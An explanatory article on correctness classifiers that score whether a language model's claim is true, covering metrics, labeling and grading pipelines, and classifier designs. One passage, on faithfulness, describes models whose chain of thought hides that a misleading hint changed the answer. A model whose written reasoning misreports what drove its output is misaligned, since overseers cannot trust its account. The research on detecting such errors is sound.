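# Classifiers that predict whether a language model's claim is correct from the claim and its reasoning

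## What does a correctness classifier do?

Language models write fluently whether their answers are right or wrong, so a reader who does not know the subject often cannot tell if an answer is correct. A correctness classifier is a second model that developers train to estimate the probability that a claim is true, as a number between 0 and 1. Its input is a question, the claim that a language model (the generator) made in reply, and the generator's reasoning. Developers can then hold back answers with low estimates or pass them to a person.

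Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) give an example of the input such a classifier would receive in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, when Toyota first came to the United States. It answered 1958, but the dataset's reference answer is 1957. Before answering, the model wrote a chain of thought, the intermediate steps that many current models produce. In it, the model dated both the first US sale of a Toyota car and the first dealership to 1958. It then noted that some sources might give 1957 for the initial import, but settled on 1958 as the commonly accepted date. Other models instead supply a rationale, a short justification that the user requests along with the answer or after it.

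Someone who doesn't know when Toyota arrived can still notice in that text that the model considered another year and dropped it without much reason. That year was the right one. One example isn't enough to tell whether this kind of hesitation goes with wrong answers, or how strongly. That takes a large collection of graded answers, and training a classifier is a way to extract the pattern from them.

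The quantity to estimate is

P(correct | question, claim, reasoning)

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) write this probability in nearly the same form in *Generalized Correctness Models*, and they call any system that estimates it a correctness model, even a bare prompt. "Correctness classifier" is a narrower term for a system trained on claims already labeled correct or incorrect. A classifier that is given the question and the claim without the reasoning estimates a different probability, from less evidence. One that is given only the question predicts whether the generator will get it right before the generator answers, and is called an assessor in the literature.

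A score of 0.3 for the Toyota claim means that, among claims that the classifier treats as similar, about three in ten should turn out to be true. The claim itself is either right or wrong. The classifier has no reference answer when it scores a new claim, so it relies on what its parameters encode about the subject, how well the generator tends to do on questions of this type, and the wording of the response.

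### Four questions about one claim

One can ask whether the Toyota claim is true, whether a given document supports it, whether the reasoning behind it is valid, and whether that reasoning shows how the model arrived at 1958. These are separate questions, and a detector that does well on one can do badly on another. The field's terms do little to distinguish them.

Support is a relation between a claim and a text. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) uses "faithfulness" for consistency with a source and "factuality" for agreement with world knowledge, but it also cites researchers who treat the source as the fact, which makes the two words mean the same thing. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a support criterion from a correctness criterion. Under the support criterion, an answer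 fails if it contains any statement that the reference does not back. Under the correctness criterion, it fails only if some statement in it contradicts the reference, or is false and specific enough to check (a date, a name, a number). Both criteria pass a bare correct answer, and both fail an answer that contradicts the reference or adds a false detail to a correct answer. They disagree when a model answers correctly and adds something true that the reference does not contain. For example, if the reference is only the year 1957, and a model replies "1957" and also correctly names the first car Toyota shipped, the answer fails the support criterion but passes the correctness criterion.

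A real example comes from *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), a benchmark in which a model describes a place from a written brief. Each small statement in the description is labelled for where its information came from and for whether it is correct. The model named the right neighbourhood for the coordinates, but the brief did not mention the neighbourhood, so this true statement lacked support. The model also misreported the number of restaurants, which the brief put at 79. A claim can also be fully supported by a document and still be false, if the document is wrong. The benchmark does not allow for this, because the brief takes precedence wherever it conflicts with outside knowledge.

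Validity concerns whether an argument's steps are true and its conclusion follows from them. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez et al., 2026) collected 237 step-by-step solutions to hard physics questions from three frontier models. One question asked which parameters of a violin model change when the player puts a mute on the bridge, and whether the last parameter in the group goes up or down. The last parameter was a resonance frequency, and the language model answered "down", which is right because the extra mass lowers the frequency. But it argued that the amplitude decreases, which doesn't support the answer because the amplitude was a different parameter in the group.

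The other example from Tu and colleagues shows the opposite. Asked who the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" is, Qwen3-8B answered Amanda Kessel, but the reference answer is Lisa Stelly. The reasoning starts with an error, placing the song on the album *American Idiot* (it is on *21st Century Breakdown*), yet every sentence fits the one before it: Kessel was a fan, she had a connection with the band, she was involved in the video. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) calls this quality plausibility, the appearance of coherence and logical consistency regardless of whether the underlying reasoning is sound.

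How often a right answer comes with faulty reasoning depends a good deal on what counts as a fault. Of the 154 physics solutions that reached the right answer, 24 contained a false step, but the error undermined the argument for the answer in only two of them, the violin case and one other. Eight errors were in an exploratory branch or the model corrected them before it concluded, seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips in algebra or arithmetic that did not affect what the question asked for. *ProcessBench* (2024), which covers mathematics and older models, also counts any erroneous step. Among solutions with correct final answers, it found such steps in 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, two sets of competition-level problems, and in 3.5% on the easiest of its four sets. A stricter definition of a fault counts fewer solutions as faulty. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*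 (2026) scored whole solutions for the quality of the process, and 66 of 996 correct answers (6.63%) scored at the bottom of the scale, which the paper calls "lucky guesses".

A false step in the reasoning is good evidence that the answer is wrong, but far from proof. Of the 107 physics solutions that contained a false step, 83 ended in a wrong answer, while none of the 130 without one did. The true link between false steps and wrong answers is probably a little weaker, because the people who looked for false steps had access to the right answers and could more easily have missed a subtle error in a solution that came out right. Even on these figures, a system that rejected every solution with a false step would reject 24 correct answers. Tu and colleagues argue that when the task is to judge the answer, it is a mistake to reject a correct one because its reasoning is flawed.

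Researchers call a model's reasoning faithful when it reflects the process that produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives the example of a misleading hint in the prompt that changes the model's answer, while the chain of thought gives no sign that the hint had any influence. Such reasoning might even be valid line by line and still leave out what determined the answer. "Faithful" is also the usual word for text that agrees with a source, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* reports that many researchers confuse the two meanings. It is easier to keep "supported" for agreement with a document and "faithful" for reasoning.

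Two studies appear to disagree about whether faithful reasoning goes with true claims. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had experts label more than a thousand chains of thought from four models. They counted unfaithful reasoning in 185 of 790 correct answers (23%) and 204 of 393 wrong ones (52%), which makes unfaithfulness look like a useful signal of error. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) found no consistent link. They measured how far a model's prediction of each step, and of the answer, depends on earlier text other than the steps that logically support it. A high value means the written argument leaves out part of what drove the output. For the answer step of the largest model they tested, wrong answers had slightly lower values than correct ones on two mathematics datasets, but higher values on a set of multi-hop questions, which require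 combining several facts.

The definitions of unfaithfulness probably explain most of this. Outsiders cannot observe the process inside a model, so Shen and colleagues had their experts look for visible signs of unfaithfulness, such as skipped steps and breaks in the logic. More than half of the cases they counted as unfaithful involved such breaks. Reasoning with a gap is more likely to end in a wrong answer simply because it may be invalid. Liu and colleagues try to measure hidden dependence alone, and little of the association remains in their results.

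### Other ways to get a score

A trained classifier is one of several ways to score a claim. Another is a prompted judge, a language model that is asked whether an answer is correct but has not been trained for that task. The judges in Tu and colleagues' experiments are of this type. The classifier may well be the same kind of network, but it is trained on graded answers, so it can learn, for example, that a particular generator is often off by a year on dates.

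A retrieval-based fact-checker fetches documents and compares the claim with them. Strictly, it checks whether the documents support the claim, so its judgment of truth depends on the documents being accurate. Another method, which needs no documents, asks the generator the same question several times and measures how closely the answers agree in meaning. This multiplies the compute needed for every answer, and it can't detect an error that the generator repeats each time.

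Another signal is the generator's own confidence. One can prompt the generator for a percentage, or show it its answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and measure the probability it assigns to the word "yes", which is called P(True). Xiao and colleagues point out that neither figure draws on a record of how often the generator has been right before, whereas human forecasters calibrate themselves by keeping such a record.

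Correctness classifiers most closely resemble reward models. Most reward models learn to predict which of two responses people prefer, not whether a response is true. Some are instead trained on the accuracy of final answers, and these differ little from correctness classifiers. Xiao and colleagues distinguish their classifier because, unlike a reward model, it receives the name of the model that generated the answer.

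### How to measure a classifier

Suppose a classifier has scored five claims, and someone has then checked which are true. An outcome of 1 means the claim is correct.

| Claim | Score | Outcome | Verdict at threshold 0.5 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | correct | 0.01 |
| B | 0.8 | 1 | correct | 0.04 |
| C | 0.7 | 0 | correct | 0.49 |
| D | 0.6 | 1 | correct | 0.16 |
| E | 0.2 | 0 | incorrect | 0.04 |

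Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the outcome. Only the verdict on C is wrong, so accuracy is 4/5. Precision is the share of claims with the verdict "correct" that are correct, here 3/4. Recall is the share of correct claims that receive that verdict, here 3/3. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.75 × 1 / (0.75 + 1), or about 0.86.

Precision, recall and F1 depend on which class one treats as the target. Someone who wants to catch errors will compute them for the incorrect claims. The classifier correctly flagged E but missed C, so precision is now 1, recall is 1/2 and F1 drops to 0.67, even though the scores and outcomes are the same as before. Papers differ in which class they target, so it is worth checking a paper's choice before comparing its F1 with another.

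All of these also depend on the threshold, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct claim scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. The three correct claims and two incorrect ones make six pairs, and the correct claim scores higher in five of them. The exception is the pair in which D, a correct claim, scores 0.6 and C, an incorrect one, scores 0.7. AUROC is therefore 5/6. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

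AUROC looks only at the order of the scores. If the classifier halved every score, AUROC would still be 5/6, although claim A would now have a score of 0.45 and every claim would fall below the threshold. To find out whether the numbers mean anything as probabilities, one needs a measure of calibration, the agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. The usual one is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the claims into bins by score, takes the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of claims that are correct, and averages the gaps with weights for the size of the bins:

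ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n is the number of claims, n_b the number in bin b, confidence_b their average score and accuracy_b the share of them that are correct. With two bins split at 0.5, the upper bin holds A to D, which have an average score of 0.75. Three of the four are correct, so accuracy is also 0.75 and the gap is zero. The lower bin holds only E, with a score of 0.2 and an accuracy of 0, so its gap is 0.2. ECE is therefore 4/5 × 0 + 1/5 × 0.2 = 0.04. This figure depends on how the bins are chosen, and with a separate bin for each claim it would be 0.32.

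The Brier score is the mean squared difference between score and outcome, computed without bins. Here it is the average of the last column in the table, 0.74 / 5 = 0.148. Lower is better. Poor ordering and poor calibration both raise it, so it is a reasonable single summary but a bad guide to what went wrong. A classifier that gave all five claims a score of 0.6 would have an ECE of zero, because three of the five are correct, but it would be useless for telling correct claims from incorrect ones. Its AUROC would be 0.5 and its Brier score would be 0.24.

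### Why accuracy misleads when most claims are correct

Qwen3-8B correctly answered 94.0% of the 500 questions that Tu and colleagues sampled from GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. A rule that accepts every answer is therefore 94.0% accurate. When Qwen3-8B judged these answers and saw the reasoning, it accepted 99.0% of them, and its verdicts were 94.6% accurate. These percentages imply that it accepted 26 of the 30 wrong answers. Its F1 comes to 0.97 with correct answers as the target, but 0.23 with wrong answers as the target.

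Claude Sonnet 4.5, judging the same answers with the same reasoning in view, was right only 70.0% of the time, making it much the less accurate of the two judges. But it caught 19 of the 30 wrong answers, while also rejecting 139 correct ones. Which judge a user should prefer depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false alarm, and accuracy doesn't reflect that. Balanced accuracy, the average of the recall on correct and on incorrect claims, gives both classes equal weight. By this measure Claude scores higher, 0.67 to 0.57.

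The Brier score and ECE have the same problem. A forecaster that gives every GSM8K answer a score of 0.94 has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of about 0.056, which is better than the 0.148 for the five claims above. Its AUROC is only 0.5, because giving every answer the same score does not separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

Recall alone is even easier to inflate. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight language models to flag physics solutions that contained an error, so recall here is the share of flawed solutions that a model flagged. deepseek-v4flash had the highest recall, 0.972, but it flagged 94.5% of all solutions and passed fewer than one in twelve of the correct ones. Its AUROC was 0.473, slightly worse than chance.

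Xiao and colleagues compared two methods that had similar accuracy but very different AUROC and ECE. Both judged answers from Llama3-70B, which gets 78.3% of the questions right on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. Llama3-70B's own P(True) had an accuracy of 0.798, hardly better than accepting every answer, and a trained classifier built on the much smaller Qwen3-8B reached 0.822. The classifier's AUROC was 0.849, compared with 0.584 for P(True), and its ECE was 0.025, compared with 0.200.

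## Where do the correct and incorrect labels come from?

To label training data for a correctness classifier, developers have a language model answer questions with known answers, then find the claim in each response and grade it against the known answer. They grade only the claim, so a correct answer with faulty reasoning is labeled correct. The classifier learns to predict these labels, including any that are wrong because of grading mistakes.

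### Questions and responses

The best questions have a single answer that is hard to guess, because a lucky guess is labeled correct even when the model doesn't know the answer. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) kept only four question types from a larger collection: who makes a product, which music label represents an artist, who wrote a work, and who is married to whom. They excluded questions about someone's profession because there are few professions and a model can do well by naming a common one.

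Some questions have no single right answer until the user says more. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers a question about phones as if it concerned cellphones, when the user meant landlines. A grader who saw only the question and the response could not detect the error. Reference answers also contain mistakes. For one of their two test sets, Gekhman and colleagues used a version of SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions, that other researchers had already filtered and corrected.

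Xiao and colleagues asked ten generators the questions in MMLU and asked eight of the ten the questions in TriviaQA, a trivia collection, producing 18 sets of graded responses. The generators answered in free text. Their MMLU responses averaged 198 tokens (words or pieces of words), and some answers to mathematics questions exceeded 1,000. Each set supplied close to 10,000 training examples and about 3,500 test examples. The test questions were the same for every generator, which kept a classifier trained on several generators from being tested on a question that was in its training data with another generator's answer.

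Developers could also skip the generator and train on the reference answers directly. *KG-Guard* (2026) compared this with training on labels made for hallucination detection, using questions whose answers are entries in a knowledge base. The detector trained on reference answers learned which entries are correct, then flagged any language model answer it judged incorrect. Both versions had the same number of training examples and the same class balance. On the CWQ question set, the purpose-made labels gave an F1 of 87.4% and the reference answers 81.7%, mostly because recall fell from 90.2% to 77.7%. On WebQSP, the F1 scores were 82.0% and 81.4%, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs. Purpose-made labels can therefore be worth the extra work on some datasets but not on all of them.

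Developers also have to decide what to do with responses such as "I don't know", which make no claim. Most benchmarks give them no credit. If developers label them "incorrect" in the training set, the classifier can easily learn to recognize them, which raises its AUROC without making it better at separating true claims from false ones.

### Grading the claim

The simplest grader is a string match, which works only after the answer has been separated from the rest of the response. In the Toyota example, a program that searched the whole response for the reference answer, 1957, would find it in the reasoning and mark the wrong claim correct. A program that required an exact match would reject "in 1957". For multiple-choice questions, a program can extract the chosen letter and compare it with the reference answer.

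Xiao and colleagues used exact match for Spider, a benchmark in which the model translates a question into a database query. Programmers can often write the same query in several ways, so exact match may mark a working query as incorrect. For MMLU and TriviaQA, they had a language model grade each answer against a reference answer. The grader has a much easier task than the classifier because it only has to decide whether two answers agree, but it can still make mistakes. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, four of which use a language model for grading, and warned that such graders may occasionally mark an incorrect bluff as correct.

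People can grade the claims instead, but that is slow, and each new generator needs its own set of labels. To avoid this work, Cao, Yang and Zhao (2023) reused datasets in which people had already marked claims as true or false to build *AutoHall*. They asked a language model to write a supporting reference for each claim, then had a language model judge the claim from that reference. If the verdict contradicted the human label, they labeled the reference as hallucinated.

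The shortcut has two weaknesses. If the model misjudges a sound reference, that reference gets the wrong label. And a reference full of invented figures is labeled factual if it leads to the right verdict. For example, the claim "CO2 emissions were much smaller 100 years ago" is true, so almost any invented statistic showing much lower emissions back then would be labeled factual.

Cao and colleagues also balanced the classes. In one run on climate claims, ChatGPT's references counted as hallucinated in 181 of 907 cases, and the finished dataset combined these with an equal number of factual ones. Balancing affects how to interpret a classifier's probabilities. If a classifier calibrated to the balanced data gives a reference a 0.5 probability of being factual, that probability rises to about 0.8 in the original mix, where factual references outnumber hallucinated ones by four to one.

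### Splitting long answers into facts

A biography or a chain of thought contains many statements, and a single label says little about them. The usual remedy is to split the text into atomic facts and check each one with a search engine. Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FactBench*, describe a pipeline that does this with Llama3-70B:

1. The model divides the response into units and gives each a type. Questions, instructions and disclaimers drop out, and only factual statements go on to the next step.
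2. It rewrites each remaining unit so that a reader can understand it alone.
3. It writes a search query, reads the results and refines the query, for up to five rounds.
4. It compares the unit with what it found and labels it supported, unsupported or undecidable.

Rewriting is needed because a sentence often depends on its neighbours. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues give the example of a statement that the difference in memory bandwidth between two graphics cards is "relatively small". Checking it requires both bandwidths and some idea of what counts as small. Gekhman and colleagues, who extracted facts from chains of thought, told their extraction model to leave out fragments such as "The year is 2001", which mean nothing without the surrounding text.

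Rewriting a statement can restore a missing name or date, but it's harder to preserve how the model used the statement. Qwen3-8B hedged when it mentioned 1957, but the shortened version, "Toyota's initial import was in 1957", is a firm assertion that the model never made. The links between facts also disappear. In the violin example from the physics solutions, the argument concerned the wrong parameter, and checking each statement separately could easily miss that.

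The two pipelines also treat a lack of evidence differently. Gekhman and colleagues gave their search-enabled checker, Gemini-2.5-Flash, four labels: correct, incorrect, unknown, and "illegal" for a statement that needs more context. They told it to choose "incorrect" if it found no evidence. *FactBench* labels a statement correct or incorrect only when there is confident evidence, and otherwise labels it undecidable. A true but obscure statement is therefore likely to be labeled "incorrect" in Gekhman and colleagues' dataset and "undecidable" in *FactBench*. A classifier trained on Gekhman and colleagues' labels may learn to treat obscure facts as false.

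Someone still has to turn the labels of the facts into a label for the answer. Under the strictest rule, one false statement makes the whole answer wrong. If each statement in a 20-statement answer is true with probability 0.95, independently of the others, only 36% of such answers pass. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues use a graded score instead:

score = (unsupported + 0.5 × undecidable) / √(number of verifiable units)

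The score adds the number of unsupported units to half the number of undecidable ones, then divides by the square root of the number of verifiable units. An answer with 16 verifiable units, of which 3 are unsupported and 2 undecidable, scores 4/4 = 1. An answer four times as long with the same proportions scores 16/8 = 2. The square root limits how much correct statements can offset the errors in a long answer. A correctness classifier needs a binary label, which requires choosing a cutoff on this score.

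### Do automatic graders agree with people?

Gekhman and colleagues report that their checker's labels were about 100% accurate, excluding facts on which it abstained. The figure comes from a manual check of 20 facts, 10 labelled correct and 10 labelled incorrect, in which every label was right. This is encouraging, but the sample is too small to be strong evidence. If a quarter of the facts the checker labelled correct were actually incorrect, a random sample of ten of them would still contain no errors about 6% of the time. The manual check also covered only the extracted facts, not the grading of final answers.

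*FactBench* has much more human data, with 4,467 units each judged by two people. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found that their pipeline's judgments correlated better with the human judgments than earlier methods' judgments did. But we can't tell from a correlation how often a grader passes a false claim or fails a true one, and those are the two error rates that matter for the classifier.

A grader can label most claims accurately overall and still be wrong about many of the claims it marks incorrect. Suppose 900 of 1,000 claims are correct, and a grader wrongly fails 2% of the correct claims and wrongly passes 10% of the incorrect ones. Its labels are right for 972 claims, or 97.2%. Only 10 of the 892 claims it marks correct are wrong, so a spot check of those labels would find few errors. But of the 108 claims it marks incorrect, 18 are correct, or about 17%.

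### What wrong labels do to the probabilities

Let a be the share of correct claims that the grader marks wrong, and b the share of wrong claims that it marks correct. Take a group of claims that are correct with probability p. The grader passes a fraction 1 − a of the correct ones and b of the incorrect ones. A classifier perfectly calibrated to the labels will therefore report

q = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

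With a = 0.02 and b = 0.10, as in the example above, the reported probabilities are:

| True probability | Reported probability |
|---|---|
| 5% | 14.4% |
| 20% | 27.6% |
| 50% | 54.0% |
| 80% | 80.4% |
| 95% | 93.6% |

The distortion is worst for the claims that are most likely to be false. Even an absurd claim scores at least 10%, because the grader labels one false claim in ten "correct". Testing on labels from the same grader won't reveal the problem, since the classifier's measured ECE on those labels is zero. Given a and b, one can solve for the true probability, p = (q − b) / (1 − a − b), but estimating a and b requires a human check of far more than 20 facts.

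The noisy labels don't change the order of the scores as long as a + b is less than 1, because q then rises with p. They do lower the measured AUROC. With 90% of claims correct and the same error rates, a classifier with a true AUROC of 0.90 would have a measured AUROC of only about 0.83.

The grader's mistakes are probably not random within each class, although all this assumes they are. If a grader tends to mark confident bluffs as correct, the classifier learns to do the same, and then even the order of its scores is wrong. A test set labelled by the same grader would count these errors as correct predictions. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) found evidence of such shared mistakes. Detectors based on language models appeared better than they were when the test labels also came from language models. When the test labels were clean, noisy training labels harmed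 fine-tuned detectors more than prompted ones that used only a few labelled examples. This is a reason to spend money on human labels for the test set first, because a test set with bad labels hides the damage done by bad training labels.

### Could a detector learn from true statements alone?

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, prove that in an idealised setting it is usually impossible to train a detector on true statements only. This matters because true text is plentiful and labelled errors are expensive.

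Karbasi and colleagues describe each possible world as the set of statements that would be true in it. The detector is given a possibly infinite list of these worlds, but not told which is real. It receives true statements one at a time, in an order chosen by an adversary, and every true statement eventually appears. It can also check whether the generator would output a given statement. After each new statement, it predicts whether the generator ever outputs anything false, and it succeeds if all its predictions are right from some point on. The paper shows that such a detector exists exactly when one could identify the real world from the same stream of true statements. Older results in learning theory show that this is possible for few collections of worlds.

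A small example shows the difficulty. Number the statements 1, 2, 3 and so on, and suppose that either all of them are true or only the first n are, for some unknown n. The generator outputs all of them. The adversary repeats statement 1 until the detector guesses that the generator outputs falsehoods. It must guess this eventually, because statement 1 might be the only true one. The adversary then adds statement 2 and repeats the two until the detector makes the same guess, then adds statement 3, and so on. In the end every statement appears, so all are true and the generator never erred, yet the detector has accused it infinitely many times. (The example in the paper, where world i consists of the multiples of i, seems to be a slip. The smallest number to appear will eventually be i, which identifies the world.)

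Labelled errors make detection possible. If the detector eventually receives every statement with a label of true or false, it only has to check whether the generator would output any statement labelled false. This works for every countable collection of worlds.

Correctness classifiers train on both correct and incorrect labels, so the impossibility result does not apply to them. The positive result still offers them little support, because its detector only looks up labelled statements, whereas a classifier is useful only for claims that nobody has labelled. The proof also needs perfect labels, since one true statement marked false could make the detector wrongly flag an error-free generator forever. Karbasi and colleagues leave open what happens with noisy labels and how many labelled errors a detector needs. Finally, the detector classifies the generator as a whole and flags it for a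 single falsehood. Current language models are already known to produce falsehoods, so flagging them this way adds little.

### Does a bad classifier imply a bad generator?

Kalai and colleagues start from a different problem, which is why a language model makes errors even if all its training text is true. They consider a base model, one trained only to reproduce the distribution of its training text. Let V be the set of valid strings and E the set of plausible errors. They turn the base model into a classifier by calling a string valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. The test for this classifier is an equal mix of valid training text and errors drawn uniformly at random. If err is the probability that the model generates an error and err_iiv is the classifier's error rate ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then

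err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration, the difference between the total probability the model gives to the strings above the threshold and their share of the training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining keeps δ small, though later training may not.

The proof starts by writing twice err_iiv as the share of valid text below the threshold plus the share of errors above it. Each error above the threshold has a probability of more than 1/|E|, so their share is at most the probability that the model generates one of them. The share of valid text below the threshold exceeds the probability that the model generates something below it by at most δ. Valid strings account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, and errors account for the rest. Adding these up gives the bound.

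A question about a birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.005. If δ is negligible and the classifier gets 20% of the mix wrong, the model gives a wrong date at least 39% of the time. Kalai and colleagues show that for facts with no learnable pattern, such as birthdays, a calibrated base model's error rate is at least roughly the share of such facts that occur only once in its training data.

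This result does not set a limit on correctness classifiers. The classifier in the theorem is the generator with a threshold, not a second model trained on graded answers, and it never sees any reasoning. The inequality also runs in only one direction. A base model that repeats one popular falsehood half the time and otherwise produces valid text has an error rate of 50%, but as a classifier it misjudges only one of the many possible errors, so err_iiv is close to zero. That falsehood would make up half the cases for a correctness classifier applied to the same model.

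## How is such a classifier built and trained?

Once developers have graded claims, they can build a classifier in two ways. They can write rules that turn each case into numbers, called features, such as how closely the reasoning matches a source text, and fit a small model to them. Or they can give the full text to a language model and fine-tune it to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether the claim is correct. The feature-based design is older. Its best-known early versions are now mostly of historical interest, but classifiers that count the words in a chain of thought still use this design.

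### Predicting errors from the words a model relied on

Ye and Durrett (2021), in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, tried to predict when a question-answering model would fail on an unfamiliar kind of text. The model was RoBERTa, a small language model by today's standards. They trained it on SQuAD, a dataset in which every answer is a phrase from a given passage, and then treated it as a black box that they could query but not change. The "explanations" in the title aren't written reasoning. They are estimates of how much each input word contributed to the answer, which Ye and Durrett turned into features in four steps:

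1. Hide some of the words in the input, run the model on what remains, and repeat this 2,048 times with different words hidden.
2. Fit a linear function, g(z) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢzᵢ, to the model's outputs. Here zᵢ is 1 if word i is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The fit minimises the weighted squared difference between g and the model's output, plus a penalty on large coefficients. The coefficient φᵢ is the attribution of word i.
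3. Sort the words into groups, such as proper nouns in the question, and add up the attributions in each group.
4. Train a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict from these sums whether the answer is correct.

Two existing methods were tried for step 2, LIME and SHAP, which weight the altered inputs differently. LIME gives more weight to inputs close to the original, and it did slightly better on all three question-answering datasets.

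Each of the three parts of the input (question, passage and answer) forms a group, and so does each combination of an input part and one of 25 parts of speech, which makes 3 + 3 × 25 = 78 groups. Every group supplies one feature with attributions and one without. Seven simpler features (the probabilities of the model's top five answers, the length of the passage and the length of the answer) bring the total to 163.

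Ye and Durrett trained the forest on 500 graded answers from each new dataset and averaged the results over 20 random splits. To measure its usefulness, they ranked the answers by score, kept the highest-scoring share, and computed the average F1 of those answers. F1 here is the usual SQuAD measure of word overlap between an answer and the reference. The table gives the area under the curve of F1 against the share kept, which isn't the same as AUROC.

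| Dataset | Model's own confidence | Features without attributions | All features (LIME) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD-Adv | 70.9 | 77.4 | 83.9 |
| TriviaQA | 76.7 | 77.6 | 78.7 |
| HotpotQA | 75.7 | 76.6 | 78.2 |

The attributions helped a lot on SQuAD-Adv but only a little on TriviaQA and HotpotQA. SQuAD-Adv adds a distracting sentence to each passage that looks much like the question but usually contains the wrong names. A model that relied heavily on the names in the question was less likely to have been misled, and the forest could learn this pattern. Among the quarter of answers with the highest scores, average F1 rose from 72.4 with the model's own confidence to 92.3 with all the features. TriviaQA and HotpotQA don't add distracting sentences, so their smaller gains are probably a better guide to ordinary use.

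The method also did well on two tasks in which the model compares a pair of sentences, but the attributions added little. In QNLI, the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. A RoBERTa model trained on a related task got about half of the pairs right, no better than guessing. Because there are only two possible answers, predicting whether the model is right amounts to choosing an answer. The forest did this with 75.0% accuracy with the attributions and 74.0% without them. On MRPC, where the model decides whether two sentences are paraphrases, the figures were 73.6% and 71.8%.

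This design's main advantage was needing few labels and no access to the model's weights. Trained on 100 graded answers instead of 500, the classifier still outperformed the model's own confidence on every dataset. But developers with access to the weights could often do better by using the 500 examples to fine-tune the question-answering model itself. That raised the area to 92.7 on SQuAD-Adv and 82.5 on HotpotQA, though only to 77.6 on TriviaQA. Attributions also take a lot of computation, since each question requires thousands of runs of the model.

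### Comparing a written explanation with its source

A year later, Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, studied explanations that the model writes itself. They prompted InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, with a few worked examples so that it would explain each answer. For one dataset, AdvHotpot, where each question comes with two relevant paragraphs and two misleading ones, they read the explanations for 250 questions and marked whether each agreed with the paragraphs. The model answered 62.0% of the questions correctly. Predicting that an answer was correct exactly when its explanation agreed with the paragraphs would have been right 80.0% of the time.

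To automate this check, they counted shared words. For each sentence E of the explanation, they found the paragraph P that contained the largest share of its words, and they scored the whole explanation by its worst sentence:

v = min over sentences E of [ max over paragraphs P of |E ∩ P| / |E| ]

One question asked how many chapters Yōko Shōji's most famous manga has. InstructGPT wrote that "Seito Shokun!" has 64 chapters, a number that comes from a misleading paragraph about a different title. The right paragraph gives 24. Only the words "Seito", "Shokun", "has", "64" and "chapters" count toward the score. Three of the five appear in the right paragraph, so the sentence scores 0.6. If the model had written 24, the score would have been 0.8. A wrong number lowers the score only as much as any other word that doesn't match. Ye and Durrett call the overlap a weak signal.

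They then combined v with the model's probabilities p in a linear model:

p̂ = softmax(W[p; v] + b)

Here [p; v] is the list of probabilities with v added at the end, W and b are the trained weights, and softmax turns the results into probabilities that sum to 1. With so few weights to fit, a few dozen labels can be enough.

In the second dataset, E-SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model gives each of the three answers a probability, so adjusting the probabilities can change the answer as well as the confidence in it. Prompting with explanations gave an accuracy of 59.4%. Adjusting the probabilities without v, using 128 labels, raised it to 65.4%, and including v raised it to 68.5%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore didn't depend on the explanation. With only 32 labels, v didn't help (64.2% with it and 64.4%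 without).

On AdvHotpot, the adjustment changes only the confidence in the answer. The area under the curve that plots accuracy against the share of questions answered rose from 64.4 to 66.0 with 32 labels and to 68.8 with 64. Rescaling one probability per answer can't change the order of the answers, so this gain must come from v. But the results varied by about three points between training sets, so the gain with 32 labels could be noise.

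The biggest limitation of the overlap score is that it needs a source text. Qwen3-8B had no passage about Toyota when it answered 1958, so there would be nothing to compare its reasoning with. A classifier for such claims needs its own knowledge of the subject, which is the main reason to build it from a language model.

### From a prompted "yes" to a trained one

The yes-or-no design grew out of P(True), which needs no training. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method. It gave the model two options, (A) true and (B) false, and used the probability of "(A)" as the score. Without worked examples in the prompt, the scores from the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. Adding examples improved the calibration more than the AUROC.

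Kadavath and colleagues also trained a model that took only the question as input. They called its output P(IK), for "I know". For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers from the generator and graded them. If 20 were right, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training set, so that the model would learn to predict about 0.67. They added a new output layer for this score and fine-tuned the whole network. On held-out TriviaQA questions, the AUROC was 0.864. P(IK) doesn't depend on the answer, so right and wrong answers to the same question get the same score.

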